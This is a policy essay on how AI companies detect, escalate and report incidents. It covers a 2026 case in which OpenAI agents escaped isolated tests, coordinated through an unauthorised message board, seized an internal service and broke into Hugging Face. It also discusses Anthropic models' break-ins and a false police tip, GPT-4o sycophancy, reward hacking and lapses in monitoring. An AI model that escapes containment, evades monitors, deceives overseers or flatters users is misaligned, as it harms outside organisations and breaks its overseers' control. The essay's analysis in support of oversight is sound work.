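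A detailed report can also reveal trade secrets or help an attacker repeat what a model did. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending different information to different recipients. Only governments would see details of how a company trains its models. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would all see safety test results, safeguards and incidents, including near-misses. These categories are hard to separate, as Kolt and colleagues admit, because a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safety measure and part of what makes the product valuable. Each additional recipient must also keep the information secure.

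Reporting also helps competitors. Suppose that a report costs the company that writes it $2 million and saves each of four competitors $1 million. The five companies together gain $2 million, but the one that reported loses $2 million. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing reports only with developers that contribute their own. If all five companies reported one such failure a year, each would spend $2 million and save $4 million, while a company that refused to report would save nothing. However, a company could qualify by submitting trivial reports and withholding the embarrassing ones.

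### A test in aviation

The model's main prediction is that people report more when they are more likely to be caught. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made it possible to test this when it began using computers in air traffic control centres to detect automatically when an aircraft failed to keep its assigned distance. The computers were in use by 1986, according to Tamuz (2004) in *Understanding Accident Precursors*. The model predicts more reports of the events the computers could detect and no change in reports of other events.

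Tamuz's account broadly supports this. The number of reports rises and falls with what people think they will gain or lose by reporting. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme run by NASA, offers pilots limited immunity if they report a possible violation. Some send only a terse note saying, for example, that the aircraft left its assigned altitude, apparently just to protect themselves from the FAA. The chapter gives no figures from before and after the computers arrived, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

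The model doesn't explain why other pilots write detailed reports of dangerous events that involved no violation, since they had nothing to fear from staying silent and gained no protection by reporting. Private pilots routinely learn to use the reporting system during training, and the pilots' union encourages its members to report. A sense of professional duty probably explains many of these reports.

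Tamuz also describes a near-miss over New York's La Guardia Airport that seriously threatened safety. Air traffic controllers didn't report it because it fell outside the formal definition of an operational error. Nobody could hold a controller responsible for it, so controllers faced no penalty for not reporting it. A narrow definition can therefore remove the incentive to report events that the rule-writers didn't foresee.

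Two decades later, the FAA made it less risky for controllers to report their own errors. Controllers' recorded errors rose by a record 51% in a year (Spence 2010, *Controller errors up 51%*). The magazine *Flying* suggested that much of the increase could be due to a new "no-fault" self-reporting policy. According to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*, the count then rose from 1,895 to 4,394 in the year to September 2012. By then, controllers could report without fear of punishment and some facilities also reported automatically, so the model would predict an increase for both reasons.

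The FAA said that flying had not become riskier, and noted that a smaller share of the incidents was high-risk. That share would be expected to fall if most of the additional reports were about minor events. But with 2.3 times as many reports, the number of high-risk incidents would still have risen unless their share fell by more than 57%. Government auditors were not convinced that changes in reporting explained the whole increase.

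### What staff at AI companies risk by speaking up

An engineer at an AI company has the same reasons for silence as the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed, and is often also bound by a contract that limits what they can say. A confidentiality agreement can cover most of what a useful report would contain. A non-disparagement agreement forbids even criticism that reveals no secrets. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign one risked losing company shares they had already earned. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the agreement.

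In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to drop such agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously. Six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't protect them well enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The letter shows that some staff felt unable to speak freely, but not how many, and there seems to be no survey of AI laboratory staff comparable to those of doctors and nurses.

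California has since addressed part of the problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the governor, recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than companies choose to disclose. Later that year the state passed SB 53, which includes such protections and took effect in January 2026. The law bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for taking serious safety concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers, and from using contracts to stop them.

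The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's rules for AI developers or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Someone who wanted to tell the state about an AI agent's false police tip or unwanted visa applications would probably have to rely on other laws for protection. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the act, so it may not protect someone who reports a near-miss that broke no rule.

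SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let these employees report anonymously within the company, and to tell them every month what has happened to their report. This could do more for everyday reporting than the ban on retaliation, since many of the Australian doctors and nurses complained that they never got feedback. But like the ban, it applies only to the kinds of danger and violation that the law covers.

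### Why some AI companies publish anyway

Silence is not always in a company's interest, since some AI companies have published damaging reports about themselves, apparently without any legal duty to do so. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, the false police tip and the eleven months in which its bioweapon filters were off for contractors. OpenAI disclosed an incident in its own tests before Anthropic began looking for similar ones.

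The model can explain some of these disclosures. Three organisations were potential witnesses to the first break-ins that Anthropic found, and Anthropic notified them three days before it published its account. Once a company has told its victims, any of them can go to the press, so keeping quiet in public achieves little. OpenAI's earlier disclosure probably also made Anthropic's less damaging, because Anthropic was no longer the only company admitting to such a failure. A company that markets itself as careful also has more to lose if someone else reveals what it hid.

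The contractor case is harder to explain this way, because there were no known victims to go to the press. The problem could still have come out, since an outsider had already told Anthropic about another one on the same platforms. But Anthropic may also have believed that other developers and the public ought to know, or that candour would earn it the trust of regulators and customers. We can't tell from the disclosure alone which of these motives it had, and all of them may have contributed.

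Even a company that discloses a lot can be selective. Anthropic's public risk report left out the examples that reflected worst on its monitoring. The companies that gave METR two incidents for its collection did so only anonymously, which suggests they were willing to share the lesson but not to risk their reputations.

Voluntary disclosure is also very uneven. All the public cases in METR's collection came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Other developers may have had fewer failures, looked less hard for them or decided to say nothing. After Anthropic published, a member of Congress asked whether it had found everything, and the Philadelphia police called its delay unacceptable. Both reactions were reasonable, but they give other companies more reason to expect criticism if they report.

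## How warnings stop inside an organisation

After an employee reports a problem, someone else has to read the report, recognise that it matters and act on it or pass it to someone who can. Between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI staff noticed three times that the company's models were getting round the limits of their training and test environments, but the models still broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

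Warnings like these can stop in several ways, and OpenAI's published record contains signs of four. Staff may file a warning under the wrong category, or judge it too minor to justify interrupting work. Two teams may each have half of the evidence. A manager may be reassured because nothing bad happened last time.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests its models in isolated environments. In many of these, it intended agents to have no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. The table, based mainly on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, lists the signs that agents were using the internet and communicating with one another anyway.

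| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who saw it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team | The report gives no decision |
| 27 June | An automated alert about suspicious network activity | Responders, who traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
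| 4–5 July | An outage of a shared internal service, then an alert | Incident responders, who found that agents had taken control of the service | Take the service offline, rebuild it and close the known routes |
| 7 July | No new signal | – | Resume cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents back online with a new message board, then the intrusion at Hugging Face from 11 July | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | None |
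| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of an attack | OpenAI staff | Ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Security staff | Investigate, and begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Security staff | Contact Hugging Face, which leads both companies to the link |
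| 21 July | – | – | Disclose OpenAI's role publicly |

A team first noticed something 46 days before the intrusion. The June alert came 14 days before the intrusion, and the July outage about a week before. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI staff gave in early August. OpenAI's later report dates it to 17 July.

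METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which took part in the attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

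OpenAI found out about the intrusion at Hugging Face partly by luck. The alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, activity the company describes as separate from the events that led to the intrusion. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an attacker had stolen them. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems, the company would probably have had to find out from Hugging Face.

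### Where each warning stopped

The June warning fell below the threshold for stopping work. The responders had traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which models try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Such a test naturally produces activity that looks like hacking. People responding to a security alert normally want to know whether an intruder has got in, and here it seemed that none had.

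But the responders had also learned that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, which the test did not call for. They should have then asked what the agents were telling one another and what else they could reach. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

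In July, staff took the problem seriously but filed it under the wrong category. By 6 July they had opened a security incident, taken the service offline, withdrawn the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's developer. This was a quick and competent response to the security hole, but it did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for holes. The agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service started running.

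OpenAI says the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time. The rebuild removed the board from the service only as a side effect, OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The security label also persisted after the July repair. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the Hugging Face intrusion "primarily as a security issue", and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

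Other people at OpenAI knew about the board. One team had seen an agent using it in May, and incident responders had identified it on 27 June, eight days before the July investigation began. The company's blog post mentions the May observation but not the June alert. The June communication gap is more surprising because the information had already reached people whose job was to respond to incidents. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models had tended to create such boards since at least May, though the researchers may have learned this only after the attack.

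An invented example shows how much an organisation can lose when its evidence is split between teams. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that agents are escaping from their test environment. Three teams each see a different sign that is ten times as likely if the agents are escaping as if they aren't.

| Signs known to one person | Chance that agents are escaping |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One | 1% |
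| Two | 9% |
| Three | 50% |

If the company stops a test when the chance exceeds 5%, each team that knew only its own sign would be following the rule by letting the test continue, but anyone who knew of two signs would stop it. The calculation assumes that the signs are independent apart from their common cause. At OpenAI the signs overlapped, so combining them would have added less, but the July leaders would still have learned that the agents were cooperating.

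Months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees warned senior executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story carried in Business Standard. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The reporters had seen the messages. The employees, who were not authorised to speak publicly, said that no new security measures followed. Outside researchers who found flaws in OpenAI's systems told the newspaper that the company had at first disregarded them too.

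OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The failure in the emails is of a different kind from the one in July. Leaders who don't know about a message board need better information, but a better reporting form won't change the decision of executives who already know about a gap in monitoring and decide that a release date matters more.

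The delay also made the problem worse. According to Willison, OpenAI began training the model behind most of the attack on 11 June, sixteen days after staff are first known to have noticed the problem. The company's technical report says the message board and the unintended internet access were available during training. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. A response in late May might therefore have prevented the model from learning some of this behaviour, as well as closing the routes it later used.

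### Normalisation of deviance

The best-known explanation for ignored warnings comes from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers had found damage to such rings after earlier flights, beginning with the shuttle programme's second, in 1981.

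In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and the company that built the boosters came to accept this damage. Each time, engineers analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety and recorded the problem as an acceptable risk. The next shuttle came back safely, which seemed to confirm their analysis. When they later found worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design, under which the rings should not have been damaged. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

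Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular account that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. Schedule pressure mattered, but largely by shaping what everyone considered normal. The warnings looked less alarming at the time than they do now because they were mixed with reassuring results, rested on weak evidence or came up so often that they seemed routine.

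The June decision at OpenAI fits this explanation fairly well. The company's technical report describes reward hacking, in which models cheat on their tasks, as common and long-standing, and says OpenAI had patched the vast majority of the cases it observed. Staff who regularly see agents break the rules of a test, and regularly fix the loophole, have less reason to be alarmed when agents do it again. The reply to the two employees also seems to show the kind of schedule pressure that Vaughan described.

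The July decision fits much less well. NASA's engineers knew the history of the damaged rings and had argued about it for years. OpenAI's leaders apparently didn't know that the message board existed, so they couldn't have come to accept it. Another of Vaughan's ideas, structural secrecy, describes the July decision better. An organisation's division of labour can hide information even when nobody intends it to, because each group passes on only a summary of what it knows. For example, a responder who closes an alert as "traced to a test" gives an accurate summary that omits the important part.

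The time scale was different too. The shuttle flew 24 times in the nearly five years before Challenger's final launch, and NASA formally reviewed the risk before each flight. OpenAI's record covers six weeks and contains only one clear decision to tolerate the behaviour. If this was normalisation, most of it had happened earlier, through the company's long experience of models that cheat in less harmful ways.

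### When a near-miss looks like a success

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested a simpler explanation in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students, NASA staff and people who worked for NASA's contractors to evaluate a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager was short of time, left a possible design flaw uninvestigated and skipped a review by colleagues. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings:

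- Success: the mission went well.
- Near-miss: the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position.
- Failure: the flaw caused the same problem, the sun was in an unfavourable position, and the spacecraft was lost.

In one experiment, participants rated a manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, and lower after a failure. Yet the manager had been equally careless in the near-miss and the failure, and only luck made the outcomes different. In another experiment, participants guiding a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when bad weather threatened. Those who knew of earlier near-misses were more likely to drive on, although everyone was told the same chance of damage.

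The experiments isolate the effect of luck well, because only the ending or the history varied. However, participants were judging a short story or playing a game, with no colleagues to object and no real spacecraft at risk. The results show that people can make this mistake, but not how often engineers make it at work.

A harmless outcome is some evidence of safety, but often much less than it feels like. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a fault is harmless and a 50% chance that it causes a disaster one time in ten. The fault then occurs three times without a disaster. If it were dangerous, the team would still have had a 73% chance of being this lucky (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The chance that the fault is dangerous therefore falls only from 50% to about 42%:

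0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5) = 0.42

The July outage was a near-miss for the outside world. Agents had taken control of an internal service and had already reached the internet in other runs, but OpenAI reports no serious harm to another company from this episode. OpenAI's staff opened an incident and rebuilt the service. Their first reaction therefore doesn't fit the mistake that Dillon and Tinsley describe, in which people treat a near-miss as a success and do little about it.

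OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The day before, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed. If anyone noticed these failures at the time, they would have looked like proof that the repair worked.

In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people become more cautious after a near-miss if they remember it as a disaster that almost happened, but less cautious if they remember it as a disaster that did not happen. This helps to explain how people can react strongly to a near-miss and still learn the wrong lesson. If a security team contains an outage within a day, people can easily remember it as a disaster that did not happen and credit the defences.

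### How obvious was it at the time?

Anyone who reads the table of dates already knows the outcome, which makes the early signals look clearer than they were. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, called hindsight bias, in 1975. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those who had been told that the British won put it at about 57%.

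OpenAI seems unsure how much to blame its staff. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post from the same day says "should have". "Could have" is almost certainly true of any disaster with warning signs, but "should have" is a judgement about what a reasonable person would have done with the information available. OpenAI hasn't published enough of that information for outsiders to check that judgement.

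Even an expert who knew about the attack could underestimate what the agents had been doing. Before the investigation, Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, had seen reports that agents were "leaving notes" for each other. Cotra (2026) recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* thinking this might be a garbled reference to the summaries that models write for themselves during long tasks. On-call staff could easily have made the same mistake in June, given that a specialist could make it in late July.

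OpenAI's report describes the alerts that preceded the intrusion but doesn't give the number of similar alerts that staff investigated and closed as harmless. Suppose that stopping a test costs $50,000 in lost time, that an intrusion costs $30 million, and that stopping the test always prevents the intrusion. Stopping the test at every such alert would then save money on average if more than one in 600 of them would otherwise lead to an intrusion.

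| Similar alerts for each intrusion | Cost of stopping every time | Cost of never stopping | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.5 million | $30 million | Stop |
| 300 | $15 million | $30 million | Stop |
| 1,000 | $50 million | $30 million | Continue |

If only one alert in 300 signalled an intrusion, on-call staff who let every test continue would be right 299 times out of 300 but would still be following the wrong policy. If it were one in 1,000, continuing would be the better policy on cost alone, even though it would eventually lead to an intrusion and an embarrassing report. Without the real numbers, outsiders can't tell from this one bad outcome whether the June decision was poor, nor can they assume that frequent false alarms excuse it. Staff also had options between stopping the test and simply letting it continue, such as letting it run while asking specialists to read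 the agents' messages.

Counting the harmless cases can also make a danger clearer. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen the rubber rings. They argued about the temperatures at which earlier flights had suffered damage, but didn't consider the flights without damage. The seven damaged flights had launched in both cool and warm weather, so there seemed to be no pattern. The pattern became clear when the presidential commission that investigated the accident included the undamaged flights. All four flights launched below about 18°C had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 launched in warmer weather.

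Hindsight also affects which warnings become public. After a disaster, reporters look for people who predicted it, and in a large company they will usually find some. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that several former employees were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Their lack of surprise is weak evidence, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they saw an event coming. Stronger evidence comes from five people in the article who said that staff had raised security concerns inside the company even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

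The two employees' emails are even stronger evidence, because they wrote them before the intrusion and nobody could change them afterwards. The employees also warned about a specific problem, poor monitoring of models during tests, and OpenAI later confirmed that its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on the tests in which the attack began. We still don't know how many equally specific emails executives received about problems that never happened.

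Nobody outside the company has been able to settle these questions. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response process, and OpenAI had excluded everything before 26 June, including the May observation. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) objects that the company under investigation chose both the investigators and the material they saw. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

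### The testers and the metrics

In an earlier case at OpenAI, the warning did reach the decision-makers, who considered it before going ahead. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubtful ideas and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

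OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

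The trial results were weaker evidence than they looked, because people tend to like flattery, at least at first, and a flattering model can do well in a trial because of the fault that the testers had sensed. A good score is no reason to dismiss someone's unease about a fault when the fault itself can raise the score. OpenAI thought that a new training signal in the update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, might have contributed to the problem.

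Hindsight can mislead here too, because testers may have had similar feelings about earlier updates that caused no trouble. A company that delayed a release whenever someone felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples of what bothered them and measured how often the model behaved that way. That might have taken only a few days, and it would have given decision-makers something to compare with the other results. OpenAI later promised to give such judgements more weight and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a possible reason to block a release.

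### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a test

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI changed how it handles warnings about models that behave in unintended ways. Its incident plan will include a specific procedure for misalignment, which should make it harder for staff to treat such a case purely as a security flaw. The procedure will list behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also state which teams must take part and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. In September, the company began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

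Automated monitors now read the models' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. The most concrete change is that OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued by default, and someone had to find a reason to stop it.

The rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June if the monitors had rated the alert as severe. The responders could not have called the alert false, because the agents were using an unauthorised message board. Knowing which test the activity came from would no longer have been enough to let the test continue. But staff who repeatedly have to pause tests because of false alarms will be under pressure to rate fewer alerts as severe.

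OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. People could then have stopped the agents in time. But an automated tool had already alerted staff two weeks before the intrusion, and a team had seen the behaviour almost seven weeks before it. Better detection would have helped in July only if the people who received the new alert had reacted differently from those who received the earlier one.

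The new monitors also don't help an employee who notices a gap in oversight rather than an incident. The two employees who wrote to executives were worried that nobody was watching a test closely enough, but they had no misbehaving agent to report. The monitors would not have raised an alert, and the 30-minute limit would not have applied to the reply.

The decision to restart may be harder to improve than the decision to stop. On 7 July the service was working again, the known routes were closed and researchers were presumably waiting to continue. Requiring a named person to approve a restart is sensible, but it would have made little difference that day unless that person had also learned what the May team and the June responders already knew.

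## What must be reported outside the company, and when

Fischer and Presta (2026) argue in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still largely decide for themselves what to report and when, and give two cases as evidence. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government after discovering that one of its agents had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and then emailed a general public inbox. It has since apologised to Australia and said it should have shared early findings before completing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory ran, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

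No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that a model has broken out of a test, so the American reporting duties come from the laws of three states. The EU has two reporting duties, one for the most powerful models and one for AI systems in sensitive uses. Many other countries have little or nothing. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

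### Three states, one definition

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the Californian law, which the other two states largely copied. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
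- A catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

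The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost word for word the same as California's. Illinois's law closely follows both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The states differ mainly on the deadline and when it starts. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, also sets 72 hours from reasonable belief. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

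### The EU's two duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

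The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

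Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. This duty was due to apply from August 2026 when the European Commission published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The EU has since postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amending regulation, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, does not list Article 73 among the postponed parts, so the duty formally already applies. But the postponed parts include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so until those apply, providers probably have nothing to report under Article 73.

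| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, Article 55 and Code | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
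| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Clock starts | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved | Awareness of the incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2 to 15 days |
| Near-misses | Only some deception | Only some deception | Only some deception | Tracked under the Code, not reported | No |
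| Internal testing | Yes, if it meets the trigger | Yes, if it meets the trigger | Yes, if it meets the trigger | Disputed | Only tests in real-world conditions |
| Who sees the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | National authority |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each country |

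The Illinois penalty figures come from a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum of 3% is $600 million, while the American maximum of $1 million is about half an hour's revenue. In the earlier invented example, reporting a failure cost a company $2 million. A $1 million fine would not make reporting cheaper than staying silent, even if discovery were certain, unless discovery also brought other costs, such as lawsuits or lost customers. New York's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report, but the act sets no fine for ignoring it.

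All three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The state offices will instead publish annual summaries without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If there are only two or three incidents in a year, hiding which companies were involved may require leaving out most of what other developers would need to know. The offices may pass full reports to other parts of government, but none of the laws requires them to warn other developers.

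### Harm as the threshold

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury, or actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which excludes nearly every near-miss. Nobody was hurt in the near-miss with the Chinese ship, so it would not have counted even if a frontier developer's chatbot had caused it and the developer had known every detail.

The attack on Hugging Face was more than a near-miss, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Still, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026, reports that Californian officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured. The law also lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight under catastrophic risk, but only if the damage exceeds $1 billion.

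Only the fourth category could arguably have applied, because hundreds of agents had coordinated through a message board they were not supposed to have, in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But someone would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and not just done something it hadn't noticed, and that this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer has to decide this about itself within 15 days, and no one has yet tested whether it would be penalized for a good-faith mistake, so it will probably decide that it doesn't have to report.

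Fischer and Presta write that, as of late November 2026, no breakout had clearly met the states' definition. That includes the break-ins by Anthropic's models. California's reporting duty for frontier developers has been in force throughout a year in which AI agents repeatedly broke into outside organisations, but apparently none of those break-ins clearly triggered it.

A definition that, apart from some deception, requires a death, an injury or more than $1 billion in damage may bring the state office few reports or none in most years, leaving it with little experience of handling one when a catastrophe comes. But the office would be overwhelmed if it received a report of every odd thing an agent did in a test, as Anthropic's reviewers nearly were by flagged transcripts. A definition based on deaths and dollars is also easier to apply than one based on what might have happened.

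### When the clock starts

The second gap is that California's deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, so a company that discovers one late can report it late and still comply. Suppose company A discovers an incident on the day it happens and reports it 16 days later. Company B has a similar incident but doesn't check its records for 200 days, then discovers the incident and reports it 14 days later. A has broken the law and B has complied, although the state learns of B's incident 214 days after it happened.

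Under New York's "reasonable belief" standard, a company can't postpone the deadline by putting off a formal decision about whether an incident has occurred, because the 72-hour reporting period starts once it knows enough to reasonably believe one has. But the period can't start before the company learns the facts. Anthropic learned of its January break-in only in August, so under any of these rules the reporting period would have started in August.

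The state laws do deal with detection indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents, and New York can fine them for not following it. If a company says in its framework that it searches all test transcripts every month but fails to do so, discovering an incident late could itself lead to a fine. However, companies write their own frameworks and can make their promises vague enough to keep easily. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent auditor check every year that they comply with the framework rules, which may make vague promises a little harder to defend.

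OpenAI staff had discovered the warning signs but hadn't understood them, which was part of the problem. The table shows how three deadlines would have applied if each discovery had been reportable. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

| What OpenAI staff found | Date | 72 hours later | 5 days later | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents using an unauthorised message board | 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
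| Agents in control of an internal service | 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| The link to the attack on Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

A regulator would have had both warnings before the attack if the deadline were 72 hours or five days, but could have received neither by then under California's 15-day deadline. The length of the deadline therefore matters a great deal for preventing harm after a near-miss, and much less once an incident is over. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, which met all the deadlines in the last row.

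The calculation is optimistic. It assumes that OpenAI's responders would have filed the June report, and that a state office would have read it, seen its importance and contacted OpenAI within eleven days, even though the responders themselves had concluded that the test could continue. But a legal duty to report unauthorised coordination between agents might have made someone ask what the agents were saying to one another.

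### What OpenAI told the EU

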